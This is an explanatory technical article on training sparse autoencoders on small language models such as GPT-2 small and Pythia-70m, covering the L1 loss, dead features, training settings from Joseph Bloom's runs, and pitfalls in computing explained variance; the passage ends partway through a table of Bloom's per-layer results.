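# Training sparse autoencoders on small language models: reconstruction quality, L1 shrinkage and explained variance

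## What a sparse autoencoder does to a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of another network as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers hope that each direction will match something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence; the network's own units seldom do. In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*) and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*) trained SAEs on small language models within weeks of each other. The design in *Towards Monosemanticity* became the baseline for later variants.

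### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It first converts each token to a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a stack of layers then revises. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which processes each token separately. Each part uses the list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. After any layer, the list is therefore the sum of the original embedding and all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

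An activation vector, x, is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and passes through twelve layers. In Pythia-70m, one of a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, it has 512 dimensions. A thousand tokens of text yield a thousand activation vectors at each layer. The SAE trains only on these vectors, not on the text or the model's predictions.

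### Neurons and superposition

A single neuron, a hidden unit of the MLP, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. To see how typical it was, one author scored neurons and SAE features for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not even form a hypothesis. Only one person rated the 162 items, but noise is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

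The residual stream offers even less basis for interpreting individual entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we rotated it, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason for the 300th entry of x to mean anything.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. On this account, the model represents each property of the text, or underlying feature, as a direction in activation space, and it represents more of these features than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, in which an active underlying feature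 makes others with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

Whether it is worth storing two features in one dimension depends on how rarely they occur. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. Storing only the first feature gives an average squared error of p. The alternative is to store the first minus the second, and to read a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. This fails only when both are on and cancel out, so the average squared error is 2p². Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller.

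Elhage and colleagues saw the same tradeoff when they trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, the networks represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The evidence for superposition in real language models is weaker than the idea's popularity might suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls it a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions, each lying along one neuron, are rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular. Some neurons also only appear to represent several features. *Polysemanticity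 or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that most neurons that fire for both senses of a word like "bank" encode the word form. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement.

These results count against SAEs on MLP neurons more than against SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons to interpret instead. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) defend SAEs on pragmatic grounds in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, arguing that a sparse, faithful and interpretable decomposition would be worth having even if the superposition hypothesis were false.

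### The standard architecture and its loss

If the hypothesis is roughly right, x is a sum of a few directions from a list much longer than x itself, and nobody knows the directions or the amounts. An SAE learns to estimate both together:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector b_dec settles near the average activation. Subtracting it recentres the inputs, to use the term in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), so the features only have to describe how each token's activation differs from the average. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature. Multiplying the recentred input by W_enc gives one number per feature, which is large when the input points along that feature's row. The encoder bias b_enc shifts each number up or down, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is f, the list of feature activations, most of which are zero. The set of features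 with non-zero activations is called the support.

The second line reconstructs the input. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is a feature's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, with b_dec added back. The columns together form the dictionary, and the number of columns is its width. On GPT-2 small, a width of 24,576 is 32 times the dimension of x, so the expansion factor is 32.

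Encoder rows and decoder columns need not match. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both the encoder and the decoder, while Bricken and colleagues let the two differ. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar directions had encoder rows tilted away from each other, which keeps one feature from firing on input that should activate the other.

Training adjusts all four sets of parameters to lower the loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

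||x − x̂||² + λ||f||₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a coefficient λ that the experimenter picks. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the 512 entries of x instead of summing it, so their coefficient of 0.004 corresponds to about 2 in the formula above.

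Ideally, the training loss would penalise the number of active features, L0, but gradient descent cannot use this count. Lowering an activation from 3.0 to 2.9 leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The count changes only when an activation reaches zero, and then it jumps. The L1 penalty instead uses the sum of activations, which falls by 0.1 in the same example, so it pushes every active feature down with the same force. This sets features that contribute little to the reconstruction to zero, but it also leaves the activations of useful features somewhat too small.

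### A worked example

Suppose x has two entries and the dictionary has three unit-length directions, 120° apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). The encoder rows are the same three directions, both biases are zero, and λ is 0.1.

Suppose first that x = (2, 0), which is twice d₁. The encoder multiplies x by each row and gets 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, and ReLU sets them to 0, so f = (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is 2d₁ = (2, 0), which equals x, so the squared error is 0. The penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the loss is 0.2.

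Now suppose two underlying features are active at once, with x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.866). The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, which gives f = (1.5, 0, 0) and x̂ = (1.5, 0). The squared error is 0.866² = 0.75, the penalty is 0.15, and the loss is 0.90. The second feature is missing from f, and the first has a value of 1.5 instead of 2.

The encoder causes this failure. The dictionary is adequate, since the code (2, 1, 0) uses the same directions, reproduces x exactly and has a loss of only 0.3. No other choice of encoder weights would get every such pair right, because the three directions sum to zero. Any encoder row that responds positively to d₁ must respond negatively to d₂ or d₃, so its output drops when that direction is also active.

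The example also shows why the decoder columns need a fixed length. In the first case, if d₁ is stretched to (2, 0) and the encoder outputs 1 instead of 2, the reconstruction and the active feature stay the same but the penalty halves. Without some constraint, training could keep shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions until the penalty was close to zero, and L1 would no longer hold down the number of active features. Bricken and colleagues therefore keep every column at length one. A common method, used in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is to rescale the columns after each training step. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe a version of the penalty that needs no constraint because it multiplies each activation by the length of its direction before summing, so stretching a direction and shrinking its activation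 to match leaves the penalty unchanged.

### Why small models

The equations are the same for a model of any size, but larger models need more compute to generate the training data. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors, each produced by running the language model. With a small model, this takes little enough compute to repeat at many settings of λ and width. Bricken and colleagues also expected a small model to have fewer underlying features, so that a dictionary of a width practical to train might cover them.

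GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m are also useful because their weights are open and researchers have long studied them. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, released SAEs with 24,576 features for twelve positions in GPT-2 small's residual stream, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes them as the de facto reference. Researchers still use both models as test beds, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes them alongside models of up to 70 billion parameters. Findings from a small model may not hold in a large one, a concern that Bricken and colleagues raised about their own results from a one-layer model.

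### The figures used to judge an SAE

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports an L0 of 51 for Bloom's SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, or about 0.2% of the dictionary. A dead feature is one that never fires on a large sample of text. Bloom's SAE has none, whereas Bricken and colleagues counted 168 among the 4,096 features of their main dictionary. A dense feature fires on a large share of tokens, more than 10% by one common definition.

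Explained variance is one minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations around their mean, so 100% is a perfect copy and 0% is no better than always outputting the mean. Some papers report the remainder, called normalised MSE or fraction of variance unexplained. Spliced-in loss is the language model's next-token loss when x̂ replaces x and the remaining layers run as usual. For Bloom's SAE, it is 0.142 higher than the untouched model's loss. Loss recovered rescales this loss so that 0% is the loss when a baseline (usually all zeros) replaces the activation and 100% is the loss with the true activation. Bloom's SAE recovers 98.6%.

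A sparse autoencoder should use few active features and reconstruct activations closely, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given training method and width, a sparser code typically means a worse reconstruction. The coefficient λ controls this trade-off.

Accurate reconstruction and sparsity are each easy to achieve alone. A dictionary of 1,536 features can reproduce every activation vector x in GPT-2 small's residual stream exactly, with one feature for the positive side of each axis and one for the negative. About 768 features are then active on each token, but they explain nothing because they only restate the coordinates of x. Raising λ until no feature ever fires makes the code as sparse as possible, but x̂ is then the same average vector for every token.

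People want an SAE to produce a dictionary that helps explain the model. For Bricken and colleagues, this means that they can describe when each feature fires and how it affects later computation, and that the features together account for a good part of what the layer does. They looked for a single number to measure this, including one from information theory, but found nothing satisfactory, so they read through features by hand and used the reconstruction error and firing rates as guides.

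## Setting up the training run: width, data, penalty and dead features

Training an SAE on a small model takes a few hours on one GPU, so most of the work is choosing the settings and checking the result. Joseph Bloom's February 2024 run on GPT-2 small is a useful example because he published the settings, the results and a mistake in the code. His release page, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, gives most of the settings.

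| Setting | Value in Bloom's run |
|---|---|
| Site | residual stream, at the input to each layer |
| Width | 24,576 features (768 dimensions × 32) |
| λ | 0.00008 |
| Learning rate | 0.0004 |
| Data | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages |
| Context length | 128 tokens |
| Shuffling buffer | about 500,000 tokens |
| Decoder bias | starts at the geometric median of the activations |
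| Dead features | ghost gradients |

Each of the twelve SAEs took about three hours to train. A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train one with about 50,000 features on a billion tokens, which he said cost roughly $10 on an A6000 GPU. At that hourly rate, the newer recipe costs about $1.50 per layer.

### Choosing a site and collecting activations

Bloom chose the residual stream because it holds the sum of everything the earlier layers have computed. He recorded it at the input to each layer, so his layer 0 SAE is trained on only the embeddings and his layer 1 SAE on the output of the first layer. Anyone who loads these SAEs has to record activations at the same points. Researchers training a single SAE often choose a site fairly late in the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used layer 8 of GPT-2 small, expecting it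 to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

The activations for 300 million tokens would fill about 0.9 terabytes per layer at four bytes per number. Bloom's code therefore ran GPT-2 during training and kept only a buffer of activations from about 500,000 tokens. Whenever training had used half of the buffer, the code refilled and reshuffled it. Storing the activations on disk makes sense when planning many runs on the same layer, because GPT-2 then processes the text only once.

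Shuffling matters in principle because tokens from one passage have related activations, so a batch from a single passage would bias the dictionary towards that passage's subject. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them. They also avoided using any activation vector twice, which they considered important for good results.

Context length mattered more than Bloom expected. Another researcher tested two of his SAEs and found much worse spliced-in losses than Bloom had reported. A third researcher found that the discrepancy arose because the tests used long passages, and these SAEs perform much worse beyond the 128th token. Bloom's figures were accurate for passages of up to 128 tokens. An SAE for Pythia-70m that had also trained on short passages did not have this problem, possibly because Pythia encodes token positions differently. SAELens'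 *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to a library that grew out of Bloom's code, recommends longer contexts, although this slows training.

### Why λ cannot be copied between runs

The L1 coefficient λ has to grow in proportion to the norm (length) of the activation vectors. Suppose we multiply every activation vector by 3. The same dictionary still works if every feature activation also triples. The squared error is then nine times larger but the L1 penalty is only three times larger, so we would have to triple λ to restore the balance between them.

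In GPT-2 small, the norm of the residual stream increases with depth, so a single λ for all twelve layers should enforce sparsity less strongly in the later ones. Bloom's results fit this, with L0 rising from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. However, a reader of his code noticed that it divides the squared error by the norm of the centred activation vector. The error then grows linearly with the norm, as the penalty does, so the effect should largely disappear. If Bloom trained the released SAEs with this version of the loss, the rise in L0 needs another explanation, perhaps that more underlying features are active in later layers.

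Published values of λ also depend on whether the code sums the squared error or averages it over the n entries of x. Averaging divides the error by n but not the penalty, so λ must be multiplied by n to compare it with a value for summed errors. For example, a λ of 0.002 with averaging over 512 dimensions is equivalent to about 1.02 with summing. Using 0.002 in code that sums the error would make the penalty 512 times too weak. Bloom's value of 0.00008 looks tiny for the same reason. If his code averages over the 768 entries, the equivalent is 0.06, and dividing the error by the norm raises it further, to about 6 for a vector with norm 100.

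Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues did their work, dealt with the first problem by rescaling the data. In the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, its researchers multiply all activation vectors by one constant so that their average norm is √n, which is 27.7 for GPT-2 small. With the error computed as a sum, a reasonable default for λ is 5. The researchers tried three values of λ on small models, with 131,072 features each time. Each cell below gives L0 followed by normalised MSE.

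| Site | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP of a one-layer model | 100; 3.1% | 39; 6.6% | 20; 13.1% |
| MLP in a four-layer model | 264; 6.8% | 70; 12.5% | 26; 18.5% |
| Residual stream of the same four-layer model | 82; 9.5% | 33; 16.3% | 9; 25.5% |

Even after rescaling, a λ of 5 gives an L0 from 33 to 70, so a new model or layer still needs a few runs at different values, starting from the default. Those runs have to be compared on L0, reconstruction error and the features themselves. Total training loss is not a fair comparison because changing λ changes what the loss measures.

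Gao and colleagues instead normalise each activation vector by subtracting the average of its entries and then scaling it to length one, so every token counts equally. This reduces the influence of the first tokens in a passage, which otherwise carry extra weight because of their large norms. Anthropic scales all vectors by a single constant, which keeps the differences in norm between tokens.

### Starting values and width

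The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors, and a few extreme vectors move it less than they move the mean. Bricken and colleagues started the decoder bias there. Bloom found that doing the same helped him avoid dense features, which had made some of his earlier runs look deceptively good. This makes sense if the bias would otherwise start far from the centre of the data, since a feature that fires on every token can supply the missing constant. In some of Bloom's SAEs, the trained bias also ended up closer to the geometric median than to the mean. However, he suspected that starting at the mean would work just as well, and Anthropic's April 2024 recipe starts the bias at zero.

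The decoder directions start out random. Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder works better than giving it random values. Each encoder row is then a copy of the matching decoder column, so each feature begins by responding to the direction it writes, though training can later move the two apart. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with about 130,000 features and found a substantially lower error.

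Each of Bloom's SAEs has a width of 24,576 and about 38 million parameters, nearly a third as many as GPT-2 small. He had previously used about 50,000 features and lost many of them during training, so a narrower dictionary with few dead features could give him a similar number of live ones with fewer parameters. Using the same width for every layer also made the layers easier to compare. The training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, suggests wider dictionaries for the later layers, where L0 was higher.

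### Learning rate and number of tokens

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Bricken and colleagues found that lower rates gave a lower loss and more real features if training ran long enough. Wider dictionaries also need lower rates. Gao and colleagues report that the highest rate that still converges falls with the square root of the width, so a dictionary four times as wide needs half the rate. The default rate in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe is 0.00005, an eighth of Bloom's, and it falls to zero over the last 20% of training.

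Gao and colleagues also measured how many tokens an SAE needs before its error stops improving. On GPT-2 small, the number grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6. Doubling the width takes about 1.5 times as many tokens, and a tenfold increase takes about four times as many. They point out that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because if the number of active features per token stays fixed, each doubling of the width leaves the average feature with 24% fewer tokens to learn from.

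By this standard, Bloom stopped early. In one sweep over widths from 2,048 to 65,536, Gao and colleagues' SAEs needed between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on width and learning rate. Bloom trained on 300 million, half the lowest figure. Gao's figures may not carry over exactly, because those SAEs fix the number of active features instead of using an L1 penalty. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would have fired about 3,000 times in Bloom's run.

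Stopping early can still be sensible, because most of the improvement comes at the start. However, L0 may still be changing after the error has settled. Anthropic describes cases in which training half as many features for twice as long changed the error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

### Watching the run

During training, L0 and the reconstruction error show whether λ is roughly right. If L0 is far above the target, λ should go up, and if the error is too high, λ should come down or the dictionary should get wider. But both figures are averages, so they can look good even when activity is badly distributed across the dictionary. Ten features that fire on every token add only 10 to L0, and they can greatly lower the error while explaining very little about the model.

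The feature density histogram shows this kind of problem. A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and the histogram plots density on a log scale because it ranges over several orders of magnitude. Bloom considers a dictionary healthy when most features fire on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. A few features above one in 100 are acceptable, such as one for tokens that begin with a space, but a large group suggests that the penalty is too weak. Dead features appear at the far left, and too many of them suggest that the penalty is too strong. Bloom came to see this histogram as one of the most important things to get right when tuning.

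Bricken and colleagues often saw two peaks in the histogram of how often features fire. In one dictionary, the peaks were near one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the features in the more frequent group were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer group were. The rarer features do fire occasionally, so a count of dead features would leave them out.

The sample used to count dead features has to be large enough for rare features to fire. A feature that fires on one in 10,000 tokens has a 44% chance of never firing in a sample of 8,192 tokens. The researcher who tested Bloom's SAEs used a sample of this size and found only 54% of the layer 1 features alive, compared with Bloom's 83%. More recent work usually counts a feature as dead only after 10 million tokens without an activation.

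### Why features die, and what prevents it

A feature with an activation of zero contributes nothing to x̂, so changing its decoder direction would not change the error. Its encoder row also receives no gradient, because ReLU is flat below zero. A feature that no longer fires on any input therefore stops learning, and it stays dead unless changes elsewhere in the SAE revive it.

The L1 penalty pushes features towards this point. A new feature has a nearly random direction and barely lowers the error, but it is penalized whenever it fires. The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* argues that the very rare features in the second hump come from the same process. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had found that such features share almost the same encoder direction while their decoder directions look random. The issue argues that these features never learned a useful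 direction and that training lowered their activations by every available route, including through weights on neurons that are weakly active on all inputs, where a negative contribution works like a lower bias.

Besides the penalty, Bricken and colleagues list a learning rate that is too high, small batches, repetitive data and very long training as causes of dead features. Gao and colleagues used no L1 penalty, but up to 90% of the features in a dictionary of about 2 million for GPT-2 small still died when they took no countermeasures.

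At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues resampled dead features, which they defined as those that had not fired for 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new decoder direction, copied from an activation vector that the SAE reconstructed badly, and a short encoder row pointing the same way, so that the feature would fire only weakly at first. This worked better than resetting the features to random values, but the loss jumped after each round and took time to settle.

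Ghost gradients, which Anthropic introduced in the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, avoid these interruptions. At each step, the code runs the dead features separately, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. The exponential's value and slope are always positive, so the dead features receive a gradient again. The code scales their combined output to half the length of the current reconstruction error, then adds a measure of the difference between the two to the loss. This trains the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The method roughly doubles the compute, but Anthropic thought this worthwhile because more than half the features in a very wide dictionary could die even with resampling.

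Bloom's code got this step wrong by applying ReLU before the exponential. A dead feature has a negative input to ReLU, so the result was always exp(0) = 1, and the encoder still received no gradient. A reader pointed this out within a day of publication. Bloom had credited ghost gradients with the low number of dead features, which was 14–20% in layers 0 to 3 and zero from layer 6 onwards. After further runs, he concluded that the later layers had few dead features because he had made the dictionary smaller. A corrected version of ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead features further.

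Anthropic found that its own version also had a bug, which treated every feature as dead at the start of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. Other training improvements had made several earlier fixes unnecessary, and by the March 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic had changed its mind about ghost gradients. Two groups had reported good results from faulty versions of the method, which suggests that much of the benefit came from something else.

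The April 2024 recipe uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients, and fewer than 1% of features die. It initializes the encoder to the decoder's transpose and raises λ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, which gives features time to learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength. Anthropic did not test each change separately, so it is unclear how much each one contributes.

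Gao and colleagues combined the transposed start with an auxiliary loss that is similar to ghost gradients but simpler. It uses a few hundred dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. The auxiliary loss has a small weight in the total loss and adds only about 10% to the compute. With both measures, 7% of the 16 million features in a dictionary for GPT-4 died.

### Which choices matter most

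In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher who advised Bloom, ranked five training choices by importance. He trained SAEs on a one-layer model of Nanda's and compared them by L0 and loss recovered. He ranked width first, resampling second, learning-rate warm-up third and the learning rate itself fourth. The warm-up starts the rate at a tenth of its normal value and raises it over 1,000 steps, both at the start of training and after each resampling.

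Shuffling ranked last, and three runs without it did slightly better than the rest. Conmy did not recommend dropping it, and the result is weaker than it seems because his data loader already shuffled the order of the documents. He also stopped many runs early and did not measure interpretability. Resampling probably ranked high because of the methods of the time. He compared it with doing nothing or with a plain reset, and his comparison did not include the transposed start or penalty warm-up.

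### Defaults in 2025 and 2026

SAELens now labels the L1 SAE a legacy architecture that is easy to train and good for learning, but recommends newer methods that control the number of active features more directly. Its example L1 run still follows Anthropic's April 2024 recipe closely, with rescaled activations, a λ of 5, a 5% penalty warm-up and a learning rate of 0.00005. The library has dropped ghost gradients and the option of starting the decoder bias at the geometric median, and it always uses the version of the L1 penalty that needs no constraint on the decoder columns.

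Much of the set-up is still used without the L1 penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) replaces L1 but keeps the rescaling and a scaled version of the transposed initialization. The penalty now rises throughout training instead of only over the first 5%. To prevent dead features, Anthropic sets the encoder biases so that every feature fires at a chosen rate at the start, and adds a small penalty on features that stay inactive. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also replace L1 but warm up both the learning rate and the sparsity penalty.

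In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70m with 16,384 features, the same expansion factor of 32 that Bloom used. They kept the transposed start and unit-length decoder columns, which are defaults in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. They also added a penalty on the size of the weights, which killed about 90% of the features. About 35% of the remaining features reappeared in runs with different random starting values, compared with less than 2% of features without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helped mainly by reducing the dictionary to a better width, but they did not test this by training a dictionary of about 1,700 features from the start.

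## Computing reconstruction loss and explained variance

Explained variance is the usual measure of how closely an SAE reconstructs its input, but researchers compute it in several ways. The same SAE can score 80% or 97% depending on the formula and the choice of tokens.

### From squared error to explained variance

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared error ||x − x̂||² averaged over many tokens. Some code also averages it over the entries of x.

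Even when two people use the same convention, an MSE is hard to interpret because activations vary more in some layers than in others. The researcher who tested two of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs measured an MSE per entry of 0.11 at layer 1 and 1.1 at layer 7, but the activations at layer 7 also had more than four times the variance. As a share of the variance, the error was 8% at layer 1 and 18% at layer 7.

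Normalised MSE is this share, and explained variance is the rest:

normalised MSE = (mean of ||x − x̂||²) / (mean of ||x − x̄||²)

explained variance = 1 − normalised MSE

Here x̄ is the mean activation vector. An SAE that does worse than always outputting x̄ gets a negative score. Rescaling all the activations and reconstructions by the same factor does not change the score.

Normalised MSE is easier to compare when explained variance is near 100%. Raising explained variance from 98% to 99% halves the error, whereas raising it from 80% to 81% removes only a twentieth.

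### Subtracting the mean

It is easy to forget to subtract x̄, which means dividing the error by the mean of ||x||² instead of the variance. The mean of ||x||² equals the variance plus ||x̄||², so it is too large whenever x̄ is not zero. Suppose ||x̄||² is three times the variance and the error is 0.2 of the variance. The centred score is 1 − 0.2 = 80%, but the uncentred score is 1 − 0.2/4 = 95%. An SAE that always output x̄ would get an uncentred score of 75%, even though it explains none of the variance.

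### Pooling tokens or averaging their scores

The formula above pools tokens by dividing the sum of all the errors by the sum of all the squared distances from the mean. Tokens far from the mean therefore count for more. The alternative is to compute a score for each token and average the scores, so that every token counts equally.

The two methods can differ a lot when a few activations are very large. For example, suppose a sample has 100 tokens whose activations have a mean of zero. For 99 of them, the squared norm is 1 and the squared error is 0.2. The last has a squared norm of 900 and a squared error of 9. The pooled score is 1 − 28.8/999 = 97%. The per-token score is 80% for each of the 99 ordinary tokens and 99% for the large one, so the average over all 100 tokens is 80%.

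Computing a pooled score for each batch and then averaging over batches gives a number in between. If we split the same tokens into four batches of 25, three batches score 80% and the one with the large token scores 98.5%, for an average of 85%. This average would change with the batch size, even with the same SAE and tokens.

### The first token in GPT-2

GPT-2 produces activations like the large one in this example. In many language models, a few entries of x are extremely large at certain positions, often at the first token of a passage. These values are called massive activations, and they are linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that, regardless of their meaning, receive a lot of attention from later tokens.

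*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures how massive activations affect explained variance. For each model, the paper finds the first principal component (PC1), which is the direction along which activations vary most. It then scores the reconstruction both with and without that direction. The SAEs keep the 64 largest feature activations on each token instead of using an L1 penalty, and they are four times as wide as the dimension of x. The scores below are for held-out text at a middle layer of each model.

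| Model | Share of variance along PC1 | Explained variance | Explained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Pythia-70m | 81.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so nearly all the error lies in the other directions. In GPT-2, those directions hold 3.15% of the variance, and the SAE fails to reconstruct 14.1% of that share, which gives a normalised MSE of 0.0315 × 0.141 = 0.44%. A code that recorded only a token's position along PC1 would explain 96.9% of the variance. GPT-2 does better than Pythia-70m on the usual score, but worse when PC1 is excluded.

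In GPT-2, PC1's large share of the variance comes almost entirely from the first position. In the paper, excluding that position and recomputing PC1 reduced the share from 96.7% to 3.9%. In Pythia-160M, the share only fell from 92% to 88%, because that model has massive activations at other positions too. Excluding the first position therefore works well for GPT-2 but not for every small model.

The paper also scored GPT-2 SAEs on only the tokens with ordinary norms. Explained variance fell from 99.6% to 90.6%, although the excluded tokens make up only about 1.4% of the text. Even 90.6% is probably slightly too high. Outside PC1, the score on the same tokens was 86.4%, a larger gap than I would expect given PC1's small share of the variance without first positions. A likely reason is that the mean came from all the tokens, including those with massive norms, which pulled it away from the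 ordinary activations and made the denominator too large.

With 64 active coefficients, the SAE explains 86% of the variance outside PC1 in GPT-2, far more than PCA does with the same number. The next 64 principal components explain 46%, and choosing the best 64 components separately for each token raises this to 64%.

### Rescaling activations and filtering out large ones

Gao and colleagues' SAEs avoid the problem differently, by scaling each activation vector to length one before encoding it. If we do this to the 100 tokens above, the errors become 0.2 for each ordinary token and 0.01 for the large one, and the pooled score drops to 80%, the same as the average of the per-token scores.

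*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that two of these SAEs, for layer 8 of GPT-2, explain 82% and 85% of the variance of the normalised activations. Both use 32 active features, and the one that explains 85% is four times as wide as the other. Removing PC1 increases the unexplained share of the variance by a factor of only 1.03 on normalised activations, but by a factor of 10.9 in the original units for the same dictionary.

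Normalising activations can lower an SAE's score without making the SAE worse. The paper trained GPT-2 SAEs with and without normalisation, then converted the reconstructions back to the original units before scoring them. Normalised MSE was 0.44% with normalisation and 0.43% without. So the units used to measure the error can account for most of the difference between a score in the eighties and one above 99%.

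Leaving large activations out of the training data has more serious effects. An SAE trained this way on GPT-2 explained 90.7% of the variance on ordinary tokens, slightly more than the standard SAE. On all tokens, its error was 3.5 times the variance, giving an explained variance of −253%. Someone who downloads such an SAE and tests it on complete passages could easily conclude that the file is corrupt. The makers of Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, removed extreme activations before training but did not specify the cutoff. In the paper's test of one of these SAEs, removing 0.8% of the tokens raised explained variance from −2% to 76%.

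### Averaging over the entries of x

Another variant computes the explained variance (R²) of each entry of x separately and takes the unweighted average, so entries with little variance count as much as entries with a lot. The pooled formula instead weights each entry by its variance.

Suppose x has two uncorrelated entries. One has a variance of 99 and a mean squared error of 1, so its R² is about 99%. The other has a variance of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.5, so its R² is 50%. The average of the two R² values is 74.5%, but the pooled R² is 1 − 1.5/100 = 98.5%.

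The plain average also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the two axes by 45° and the errors are also uncorrelated, each new entry has a variance of 50 and an error of 0.75. Both entries and their average then have an R² of 98.5%, although the reconstruction is the same. This is a drawback in the residual stream, whose axes have no special meaning. Pooled explained variance does not change under rotation.

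Giving low-variance directions more weight can still be useful, and this can change which SAE looks better. Whitening rescales the activations so that the principal components have more nearly equal variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that training on whitened activations from Qwen-2.5-7B made the total error 2.4 times larger but cut the error outside the first principal component (PC1) by 39%. Whitening looks harmful by the usual explained variance, which fell from 99.96% to 99.90%, but explained variance outside PC1 rose from 68% to 80%.

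### Training data or held-out data

With millions of tokens and a modest width, memorising the training activations seems to do little to improve an SAE's score on them. The GPT-2 SAEs in the table above were trained on 5 million activation vectors, each used about 16 times. Outside PC1, they left 14.1% of the variance unexplained both on a sample of the training data and on held-out text. For Pythia-70m, the error was slightly higher on the training sample (11.6%) than on held-out text (11.3%).

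Explained variance can depend more on the kind of text than on whether the SAE has seen it. When the researcher testing Bloom's SAEs switched to OpenWebText, Bloom's training dataset, explained variance rose from 92% to 95% at layer 1 and from 82% to 86% at layer 7. A score on held-out text similar to the training data is weak evidence of how well the SAE will do on code or another language.

### Bloom's results by layer

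Bloom published explained variance and L0 for all twelve of his GPT-2 SAEs.

| Layer | Explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.2 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.7 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.8 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.8 |
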